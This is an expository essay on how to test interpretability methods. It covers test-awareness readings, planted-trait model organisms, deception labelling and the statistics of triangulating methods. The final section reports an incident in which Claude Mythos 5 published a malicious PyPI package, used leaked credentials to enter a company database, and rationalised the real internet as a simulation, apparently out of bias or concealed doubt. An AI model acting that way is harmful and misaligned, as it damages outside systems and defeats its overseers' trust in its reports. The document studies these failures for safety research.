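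The researchers first compared tests with real use, using 50 transcripts from Claude Code, a programming tool, in use inside Anthropic as a baseline. The method flagged two of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this as an approximate noise floor and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said that it might be in a test. But two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true floor between about 0.5% and 14%, so a rate only slightly above 5% may be noise.

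They also steered the model, using directions built much like some of those in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards "this is a test" raised the NLA's rate and steering away lowered it, even on exam questions where the model never voiced suspicion. But steering directly changes the activations that the NLA reads, so the result shows that the NLA can detect this direction, not that the direction amounts to a belief.

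Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

All three changes had the predicted effect. The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts don't by themselves rule out that the verbalizer was guessing from exam-like material. Steering makes guessing less likely to be the full explanation, because it changed the readings while the prompt stayed the same. Recognising a test is also different from believing that one is taking it. The grader counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness because it names a well-known programming benchmark, but a person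 can recognise a question from a famous exam without thinking that anyone is examining them.

The method did worst on a blackmail test, where the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own text did. One reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But even at tokens right next to such remarks, the descriptions did not show this awareness. So if an NLA's descriptions don't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one.

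Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these rates only for comparisons. Nobody has established how the NLA's rate relates to the strength of a model's belief, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. The rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts and sampling 200 would flag about 18%, even if the model's beliefs were the same. A comparison avoids this problem if both conditions use the same number of tokens and the same grader. It can then show that realistic prompts reduce the rate, but not how suspicious the model was to begin with.

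### Whether planted traits are too easy to find

Training a model on a single subject may leave traces that ordinary training does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in 33 organisms. They ran each organism, and the model it came from, on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. At each of the first five tokens they calculated the average difference

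δ = average of (h after training − h before training)

where h is the activation at a middle layer. They then translated δ into words and used it to steer the organism. One organism had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its δ produced words such as "Culinary", and steering with it turned the answer to a request for a joke into text about cake baking. An agent that had these results and could put five prompts to the models identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of organisms. The best agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

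A method that does well on these model organisms may be detecting traces of narrow training that a released model might not have. Minder and colleagues found that the kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

They also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data partly remedies this. When half the mixture was unrelated text, agents on average could at most name the broad subject. However, some models then learned the planted facts less well, so researchers may have to choose between a realistic model organism and one that clearly has the trait.

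The objection applies to some results more than others. Half of the conversations used to train some of the *AuditBench* organisms were ordinary, and white-box tools gave little or no benefit on those organisms. The NLA did not compare the organism with an earlier version, and the organism's training covered dozens of biases rather than one subject. But researchers had still planted the objective, and Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not represent those in real models.

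### What counts as a deceptive model

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that deception detectors face a more basic difficulty, because researchers lack the examples needed to test them. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To label an example, a researcher has to know what the model believed and wanted, and three problems make that difficult.

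A false statement may be a reflex rather than an attempt to deceive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

The model may also be playing a role. In one dataset, it plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its character's posture and steady gaze, which looks more like writing fiction than trying to fool a reader.

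Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to give up the new identity. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a deception detector should not flag it.

Planting a belief during training doesn't remove these problems. Anthropic has found that training a model on invented documents only sometimes implants a genuine belief, so researchers still have to test what the model believes, as they would with any other model. If they have also trained it to hide the belief, they can't find out just by asking it.

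Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that deception detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors fail. To tell strategic deception from habit, they suggest changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. For example, a dog that keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical is more likely to be whining out of habit. For current models, they consider it sound to label a response as deceptive when the stated reasoning includes a plan to deceive, although a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that the model never puts into words. Models that act as agents may be easier to label, because their actions can contradict what they say.

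The labelling problem also matters less when the auditor only has to find a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues know that one of their model organisms favours Anthropic's researchers, whatever it believes about them. Success rates from their games are therefore good evidence of how well auditors can find hidden behaviour in similar organisms, but much weaker evidence of how well they can detect an intention to deceive.

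Researchers can get closer to testing for beliefs by planting ones that affect more than what a model says. Smith and colleagues point to models trained to believe that the user is a man or a woman, and not to reveal this. The belief still changes how the models behave, so researchers can check for it without relying on the models to state it.

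## What agreement between several methods is worth

Testing a method on models with planted traits reveals some of its mistakes but doesn't remove them, so an investigator will usually want more than one method. Triangulation means testing one claim with several methods whose errors have different causes. If a probe, a translated activation and a resampling test all suggest that a model's explanation is false, the explanation can be true only if all three are wrong. The likelihood of that depends on whether a single fault could cause all three errors.

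### Three alarms

Suppose 10% of a model's explanations don't match its internal processing. An investigator has three tests, each of which flags 70% of the mismatches and wrongly flags 10% of the matches. Among 1,000 explanations, one test would flag 70 of the 100 mismatches and 90 of the 900 matches. An explanation flagged by that test therefore has a 70 / (70 + 90), or 44%, chance of being a mismatch.

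If the tests' errors are independent, three alarms are much stronger evidence:

- mismatches that set off all three tests: 100 × 0.7³ = 34.3
- matches that set off all three: 900 × 0.1³ = 0.9
- chance of a mismatch: 34.3 / (34.3 + 0.9) = 97%

But if the other two tests merely repeat the first, three alarms occur whenever one does, and the chance is still 44%.

Tests have independent errors when, among explanations that don't match the model's processing, one test's result gives no information about another's, and the same is true among explanations that do match. Their results can still be related overall, since tests that work should tend to flag the same explanations.

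The philosopher William Wimsatt uses the same arithmetic in his 1981 chapter *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 2012). If each of m independent methods fails with probability p, they all fail together with probability pᵐ, so adding methods makes a joint failure less likely. An argument whose m steps must all be right succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so adding steps makes it less reliable. Many interpretability methods are arguments of this kind. A translated reading, for example, may require the activation to contain the relevant information, the translator to describe it correctly and a grader to interpret the description correctly. If each step is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time.

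Even a small fault shared by all three tests can make their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose 1% of the matching explanations contain exam-like wording that sets off all three tests. Each test's false-alarm rate rises only from 10% to about 11%. But nine matching explanations now set off all three tests because of the wording, and about 0.9 others do so by coincidence. The chance of a mismatch after three alarms falls from 97% to 34.3 / (34.3 + 9.9), or 78%. To notice the problem, an investigator would need to know how often the tests raise false alarms together, as well as their separate error rates.

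### Three clean results

Clean results seem even more convincing if the tests' errors are independent. All three tests would then miss 100 × 0.3³ = 2.7 mismatches and pass 900 × 0.9³ = 656.1 matches, so the chance of a mismatch after three clean results would be 2.7 / (2.7 + 656.1), or 0.4%.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a blind spot, meaning a class of mismatches that all of them would miss. For example, hint tests, deception probes and translated activations might all fail to expose the mismatch between Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 and what it computed.

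Suppose 20 of the 100 mismatches are invisible to all three tests, and each test catches 70% of the other 80:

- visible mismatches that all three tests miss: 80 × 0.3³ = 2.16
- all mismatches with three clean results: 20 + 2.16 = 22.16
- chance of a mismatch: 22.16 / (22.16 + 656.1) = 3.3%

This is eight times the earlier figure, assuming that invisible mismatches never set off even a false alarm. If they set off false alarms as often as matches do, about 14.6 of the 20 pass all three tests, and the chance is 2.5%. Checking the tests on planted mismatches might not reveal the problem, because researchers can plant only the kinds they have thought of. If those were all visible, each test would still appear to catch 70%.

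Even unlimited tests with no false alarms would catch only the 80 visible mismatches if they all had the same blind spot. They would pass all 900 matches and the 20 invisible mismatches, so a case that passed every test would still have a 20 / (20 + 900), or 2.2%, chance of being a mismatch. To lower that chance, the investigator needs a method that can detect some of the 20.

Additional clean results can count against a model. If invisible mismatches never set off false alarms, all 20 pass ten tests, but only about 314 of the 900 matches do, because each test wrongly flags 10% of them. The chance that a model passing all ten tests is a mismatch therefore rises to 6%. Mismatches could avoid false alarms this way if a model had learned to avoid whatever sets off the tests. Any reading loses value once developers train a model against it, because the model can learn to change the reading without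 changing what it was meant to detect.

The blind spot has little effect on how strongly alarms indicate a mismatch. With the same 20 invisible mismatches, the chance of a mismatch after three independent alarms is still 97%. An investigator therefore has to worry most about shared causes of false alarms when relying on alarms, and about mismatches that every test would miss when relying on clean results.

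### Why methods make the same mistakes

Methods that look different often use the same activations. If an investigator applies a probe and an NLA at the same layer and token, both will miss a suspicion the model represents at a different layer or token. Both may also respond to the same misleading pattern. Checking a second layer or running a behavioural test would guard against these errors better than using a second tool at the same place.

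The tool may also share the model's knowledge. An NLA's verbalizer does, because it starts as a copy of the model. Suppose Haiku writes that it carried the 1, and a verbalizer made from Haiku describes an activation as "carrying the 1". Both statements might come from the many explanations of addition in Haiku's training text, so their agreement would add little evidence beyond Haiku's own statement.

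Readings can also reflect nearby text. If a prompt includes a statement that everything is a simulation, the model's reasoning will probably mention a simulation. A probe trained on that word may respond, and a translation may include it. These three results would agree even if the model had read the statement without believing it. Changing the evidence while keeping the statement would help distinguish belief from reading.

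Different methods can also share errors through their grader. A language model often has to decide what a transcript or a description means, and if the same model grades both, one misunderstanding can affect both results. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly warns that a judge from the same family as the model under study may share its mistakes and overstate how closely two texts match in meaning. Long prefers fixed rules or human checks where these are practical.

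The same person may choose the probe's training sentences, the steering direction, the grader's instructions and the questions for an activation oracle. If that person thinks of tests only as exams, all four methods may detect exam-related content and miss other signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

Wimsatt describes a case in biology where many researchers shared such assumptions. Almost all of twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups over others, predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm selection between individuals. When he examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker, and every model contained at least three of them. The models came from both supporters and sceptics of group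 selection, so Wimsatt attributes the error to a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. Because they shared assumptions, the models were not independent, even though they had different authors and equations.

### Checking what the methods agree about

Two methods can also agree because both measure something other than what the investigator intended. Psychologists faced this problem with personality and intelligence tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. A correlation is 1 when two scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

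Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. In data from 1934, children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test that was also supposed to measure courtesy. The ratings seem to have depended more on how the children rated one another than on courtesy.

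An investigator could use the same check on a language model. Suppose they score several hundred transcripts for whether the model suspects a test and whether it recognises danger, once with a probe and once with an NLA. The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets show how well each measure agrees with itself on a second sample of tokens.

| | Probe: test | Probe: danger | NLA: test | NLA: danger |
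|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: test | (0.90) | | | |
| Probe: danger | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| NLA: test | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| NLA: danger | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The NLA's and the probe's scores for suspicion have a correlation of 0.45. This is not enough to confirm that both measure suspicion, because the NLA's suspicion score correlates almost as well with the probe's danger score (0.40). Both tools may be responding to something broader, such as a resemblance to a safety exercise. The probe's suspicion and danger scores also correlate much more strongly with each other (0.70) than the two tools' suspicion scores do.

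Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, the correlation between two methods' measures of the same trait should be well above zero. Second, it should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Third, it should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. The measures of suspicion meet the first requirement, barely meet the second and fail the third. The measures of danger meet the first two but also fail the third, because their correlation of 0.65 is below the 0.70 between the probe's measures of suspicion and danger. Checking the fourth properly requires at least three traits.

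The investigator could improve the test by choosing transcripts that have suspicion without danger or danger without suspicion, such as harmless exams and dangerous requests from real users. Without such cases, even a perfect detector of suspicion would correlate highly with a detector of danger.

Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, ranging from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between methods as different as possible. Running the same probe on two samples of tokens tests its reliability, so even a correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that the probe measures suspicion. Psychologists still use the framework. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes a modern version, partly because newer statistical models of the framework's matrices often fail to produce a solution and because traits and methods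 can be hard to tell apart.

### Repeating one method or adding another

Positive results from one method can sometimes support a hypothesis more than the same number of positive results from several independent methods, as Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed for instruments in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, sets out their model. An instrument is either reliable, and always right, or unreliable, and gives random answers that have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an instrument is reliable, and an unreliable one reports a mismatch 10% of the time. She gets two reports of a mismatch. The factor by which they multiply the odds depends on where they came from:

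- one instrument used twice: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1²) / (0.8 × 0.1²) = 26
- two independent instruments: [(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1)]² = 12.25

If the initial chance of a mismatch is 10%, two reports of a mismatch from one instrument raise it to 74%, while one report from each of two instruments raises it to 58%. An unreliable instrument seldom reports a mismatch twice in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument is reliable. With two instruments, only one report supports the reliability of each.

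The result depends on unreliable instruments making new random errors each time. Landes contrasts this with a model by François Claveau in which an unreliable instrument always gives the same answer. Suppose 10% of unreliable instruments always report "mismatch". A second report from the same instrument then adds nothing, so the odds of a mismatch rise only by a factor of 3.5, to a 28% chance. Two independent instruments that both report "mismatch" still multiply the odds by 12.25.

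A probe is closer to Claveau's stuck instrument, since it always gives the same score to the same activation, so running it again teaches the investigator nothing. Running it on reworded prompts may reveal sensitivity to wording, but a probe that tracks obedience will probably track it in every version. An activation oracle that gives varying answers is closer to the random model, so repeating a question can help reveal random errors.

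Philosophers disagree about how often variety of evidence fails to help. Claveau also found cases in which making two instruments slightly more independent weakened their combined evidence. Landes argues that these cases came from an inconsistent measure of independence, and they disappear under the measure he proposes. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* uses a more realistic model, in which reliable instruments sometimes err and unreliable ones are biased but don't always give the same result. Variety still sometimes fails to help in this model, but in a considerably smaller range of cases. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* finds failures in more circumstances than earlier work suggested, including some that can occur no matter how likely the sources are to be unreliable. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a new tool is always better than another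 careful trial of the old one, and needs to know what kind of error each would reveal.

### Choosing a test that could separate two explanations

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that statistical independence is the wrong standard for diverse evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other kinds of pollen, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first kind as the cause. Inorganic dust also jiggled, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were far from independent, since all used particles suspended in water and could have shared many faults. They were valuable because each new one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

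On Schupbach's account, a new test should discriminate between the favoured explanation and a remaining rival. The favoured explanation should account well for one result, and the rival should account well for its absence. To measure how well a hypothesis h explains a result e, he uses

E(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

where P(h | e) is the probability of h given e. The measure runs from −1 to 1.

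Suppose an NLA's descriptions mention a test. An investigator thinks it equally likely that the model suspects a test and that the verbalizer is guessing from exam-like material in the activation, and she ignores other possibilities. She keeps the prompt the same and steers the model away from its internal direction for "this is a test". She expects the mentions to disappear with a probability of 80% if the model suspects a test and 10% if the verbalizer is guessing. The probability that the model suspects a test then rises to 89% if the mentions disappear and falls to 18% if they persist. On Schupbach's measure of explanatory power, the model's suspicion scores 0.66 as an explanation of the mentions disappearing, and guessing scores 0.76 as an explanation of them persisting. The experiment therefore separates the two explanations well, although it uses the same NLA throughout.

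Schupbach's account gives better practical advice than a general demand for different methods. But an investigator can rule out only the rival explanations she has thought of. Methods may share a blind spot that nobody has listed, and using methods that work very differently has some chance of revealing it by accident. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) also questions how far Schupbach's account extends to theoretical models.

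Robert Hudson's book *Seeing Things* is more sceptical about agreement between methods. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hudson argues that defenders of such agreement have never made clear what it means for methods to be independent, and that scientists should rely on their single most reliable method. He also recommends targeted testing, in which researchers seek independent evidence about which of their methods to trust.

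Hudson is right that a good test can be worth more than several poor ones. Suppose a test catches 95% of mismatches and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. An alarm from it has a 95 / (95 + 18), or 84%, chance of being correct, compared with 44% for three tests that repeat one another. But if one of the weaker tests also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to 97%, so the weaker test still provides useful evidence. The review also argues against ignoring weaker evidence, using a medical example. If one small randomised trial suggests that a drug reduces deaths and ten large but less rigorous studies suggest the opposite, doctors shouldn't ignore the ten studies.

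Hudson's advice is especially hard to follow when studying what a model believes, because nobody has the error rates needed to tell which method is most reliable.

### A rule for accepting circuits across languages

Long's paper turns triangulation into a rule for deciding whether a circuit really produces a behaviour. Multilingual models suit this test because researchers can change an input's language without changing its meaning. A circuit that responds to meaning should pass the test in every language, while one that depends on English spelling or punctuation should fail.

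One of Long's examples is translation into French, where the model has to choose masculine, feminine or inclusive wording. A score M is high when the model favours inclusive forms such as the pronoun "iel". The source text may be in English, German or Spanish, and researchers may find a different circuit for each. They then intervene on these circuits and check four predictions:

- Necessity: disabling the circuit lowers M by at least a set amount.
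- Sufficiency: patching in the circuit's activations from a sentence that requires a different gender changes M in the right direction, by at least a set amount.
- Stability: patching in activations from a sentence with the same meaning in another language hardly changes M.
- Cue control: patching a separate circuit that identifies the language or script also hardly changes M.

The first two predictions test the circuit's effect, and the other two test whether that effect depends on meaning. Because languages may encode the same content differently, Long allows a learned conversion between their activations before patching. The overall score is

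T = interventions with the predicted result / all interventions sampled

Researchers accept the set of circuits only if T reaches a threshold both overall and for each language. With a threshold of 0.8, circuits that scored 0.96 in English, 0.94 in German and 0.62 in Spanish would fail, although their average is 0.84. Researchers first apply the rule to placebos, such as random circuits, and set the threshold so that only a small chosen share of them pass.

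Long proposes experiments on the Gemma, Llama and Mistral model families and on a dedicated translation model, but reports no results. The experiments would compare how many circuits this rule and four existing methods accept. That comparison can't by itself show which rule is best, because a strict rule may reject genuine circuits along with false ones. Planting circuits whose role is known would allow a fairer test.

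The rule triangulates across languages more than across methods. Every check changes activations, so one fault in that technique could affect all of them. A backup component could make a genuine circuit fail the necessity test, and a hidden route could make a false one pass. Long limits how far patched activations may differ from the originals, but Liu and Chen found that such distances can be a poor warning sign. Long also acknowledges that several circuits may pass. The placebo step would be the most useful part for investigators to borrow. They could run a whole set of methods on cases with nothing to find and count how often all the methods give false positives together.

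Agreement across languages also depends on what researchers compare. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) separates agreement about outcomes from agreement in visible reasoning. A model might answer a question correctly in two languages but give different supporting claims or order its steps differently. The paper scores outcomes 0 if the answers in all languages are correct or all are wrong, and 1 otherwise, so two different wrong answers count as consistent. Even identical reasoning in every language wouldn't show that the reasoning was faithful, since a model could learn to give the schoolbook account of carrying in each language without adding that way.

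### Combining behaviour with probes

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined more clearly different kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to move one step at a time through grids of open squares and walls to a goal, with the whole grid given in the prompt. They then examined whether the model's moves and internal states made sense as the pursuit of that goal.

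The behavioural tests mostly suggested that they did. The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids with more walls, as expected on harder tasks, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. But when there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short paths, one with a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model wanted the key or had a habit of moving towards keys.

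The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A two-layer probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. On grids where its accuracy was 76%, a linear probe's was only 39%. The reconstructed maps were blurred but placed the model and the goal close to their true positions.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 87% were optimal on the real grid. The grid was in the prompt, so a map that only copied the prompt would also agree with most moves. The moves that were wrong on the real grid are more informative. On average, 58% of these were right on the reconstructed map, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a good way to separate the two explanations,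 but it needs a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right.

Another probe predicted the model's plan. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The map and plan probes both used activations from the same few tokens, although the main map results came from before the reasoning. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

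Patching gave a different result. The researchers patched in activations from grids where they had moved either the model's position or the goal. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, at the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the move. The probes are evidence that the activations contain a rough map, and the behaviour is evidence that the model usually heads for the goal. But the patching hasn't yet shown that the model uses the map to reach the goal, and Arghal and colleagues leave that question open.

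### When methods disagree

An investigator could settle a disagreement by majority vote, but this is a poor guide to the probabilities. Return to the three independent tests and suppose that two raise an alarm and one is clean:

- mismatches with this result: 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 14.7
- matches with this result: 900 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.1
- chance of a mismatch: 14.7 / (14.7 + 8.1) = 64%

If two of the three methods raise an alarm, there is still more than one chance in three that the explanation is true. If only one does, the chance that the explanation is false is 8%, slightly below the original 10%.

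Voting also gives every test the same weight, even when some are more informative than others. Suppose one test catches only 30% of mismatches but has a false-alarm rate of 2%. An alarm from it multiplies the odds of a mismatch by 15, while a clean result from one of the ordinary tests divides them by three. Together, the two results raise the chance of a mismatch from 10% to 36%, whereas a vote would count them as a tie.

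Before combining such results, the investigator should check that the methods tested the same claim at the same point. A probe at the end of a prompt and a translation from the middle of the reasoning might differ because the model's conclusion changed between those points. A model can also represent a map without using it, so a probe that finds the map and a patch that has no effect on the output could both be correct.

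Wimsatt argues that if the methods did test the same thing, their disagreement can teach researchers about both the object and the instruments. Researchers should ask what single situation could have produced both results, given how each instrument works. In one of his examples, scientists combined many images of Mars to remove random noise. This also removed Mars's moon Deimos, which was in a different place in each image. The scientists knew the moon was there, so they could adjust the process to recover it. A method that averages readings over many tokens could lose a brief suspicion in the same way.

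Disagreement between methods sometimes exposes a false result. Schupbach recounts how early electron microscopes showed bag-shaped structures in bacteria, called mesosomes. They appeared only when researchers prepared the sample in certain ways, and scientists concluded that the preparation had created them. An investigator can look for similar effects by changing one part of a method at a time, such as the grader, the layer or the wording of the question. If a reading appears only with one grader, that grader is the first thing to check.

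In the grid experiments, the model may have spread its map over several layers, so that changing one had no effect, or the probes may have found a copy that the model didn't use. Researchers could test this by patching increasing numbers of layers at the tokens where the probes worked, while leaving the grid's own tokens alone. If the moves began to follow the altered map, that would support the first explanation. If they never did, even with every layer patched, the second would be the better explanation. More probes at those tokens couldn't distinguish the two, because they would succeed in either case.

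## A full investigation of what Claude Mythos 5 believed

During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model called a tool that returned 492 but reported the result as 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA, whose descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its own answer beforehand and reported that instead. An attribution graph, which uses no translator that could produce a false explanation, confirmed this. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the 491 came from the model's own calculation, but not that the model meant to mislead anyone.

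In a second puzzle from the same audit, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language. This evidence is even firmer than in the first puzzle, because those pairs are in the training data whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate.

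In both cases the investigators could check the reading against other evidence, such as a traced route to the answer or a set of training files. A model's beliefs about its surroundings are much harder to check.

### A belief taken at face value

Anthropic faced that problem with Claude Mythos 5. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a target to retrieve secret data. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Over about 1,880 actions, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In its stated reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

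In July Anthropic took this stated belief at face value. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, the company withdrew the inference and concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated. At least four accounts of the model's state could fit such a transcript:

- Honest mistake: it weighed the evidence fairly and reached the wrong answer.
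- Biased belief: it believed in the simulation, but partly because that belief allowed it to continue.
- Concealed doubt: it internally represented that its targets might be real, and its text omitted or denied this.
- Indifference: it never settled the question, because the answer made little difference to what it did.

These can overlap. A model might have a biased belief about most of its targets and an unspoken doubt about a few.

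### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. The researchers showed each tool output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original transcript, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases (about 1%). It described the output as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real 27% of the time.

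Part of this gap arises because the researchers asked the copies a question nobody had asked the original model. But that can't explain why the original almost always chose the simulation when it took a view.

A better rival explanation is that the original model had good reason to be sceptical. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, and much of its environment really was simulated. Readers who weigh the same evidence fairly can still disagree if they start with different odds. Suppose a real system is twice as likely as a simulated one to produce a certain output. After seeing that output, a reader who started with even odds should put the chance that the system is real at 67%, while one who started at 5% should put it at less than 10%.

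However, a fair reader's estimate should rise as such evidence accumulates. Ten independent outputs of this kind would raise the second reader's estimate from 5% to 98%. They would be much weaker evidence if one elaborate simulation could produce all ten, but they still shouldn't make the reader more confident that the system is simulated.

Mythos 5's answers moved the other way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went live at around action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier transcript to save space.

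The late jump counts strongly against an honest mistake, since shortening the record gave the model no new evidence about the internet. But the jump doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. The model may have wanted to continue, or it may have been staying consistent with hundreds of its own earlier statements about a simulation. An earlier compaction was followed by a fall instead of a jump, so the model's answers seem to have depended heavily on what the context happened to contain.

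### Answers in private and under pressure

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when it was told that operators wouldn't see its answer. It did so 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note hidden from operators. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, which would support the view that it was concealing doubt.

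The model may instead have taken the invitation to confide as a hint that it had something to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering model organisms towards honesty often produced false confessions, and a promise of privacy could have a similar effect. Anthropic's other results don't rule this out. The researchers could test it by offering the same privacy for a question with a known answer, such as whether the model had deleted a file it never touched. If false admissions also doubled, the 27% would be weak evidence of hidden concerns.

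Another comparison found an even smaller difference. The model acknowledged harm in 13% of answers given immediately after dangerous actions and 17% of those given after other actions. This might reflect a slight tendency to excuse what it had just done, or it might be noise.

When the model conceded a small chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it then asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%.

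Anthropic argues that the contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. That follows only if the belief stayed the same between answers, and the model could have reconsidered or had no stable estimate to report. But the second question contained no new evidence that the target was simulated, only the argument that a 5% chance of harm was a reason to stop, and the model responded with a lower estimate. This is good evidence of bias, whether or not the model was also being dishonest.

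### Editing the evidence

Because answers to questions are still only text, Anthropic also tested what the model did. The researchers edited the evidence it had seen just before it committed to the upload, then re-ran it from that point for several steps. When they added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details, the model stated that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw. In one run it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

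This looks like indifference, but the model may have meant "might be real" as a minor reservation. When the researchers asked whether its actions could affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they could 10% of the time without edits and 17% with the realism cues. These figures combine re-runs from two points in the transcript, and the error bars overlap. The cues had a much clearer effect on what the model wrote than on its answer to this question.

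An unambiguous notice did change the model's behaviour. When the researchers added a line to a tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

This result rules out complete indifference. It is also evidence against the strongest version of concealed doubt, in which the model knew all along that the host was real. In that case, it would have learned nothing new from the notice, though the notice could still have removed an excuse.

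The notice might instead have worked as a signal to stop, whatever it said about the host. Anthropic found that a plain reminder of which systems were in scope could also stop the model. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 55% when it had taken one turn since, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. The best evidence that the model responded to the notice's content is the 22% of runs in which it looked for a simulated alternative, because a stop signal alone would have given it no reason to look for one.

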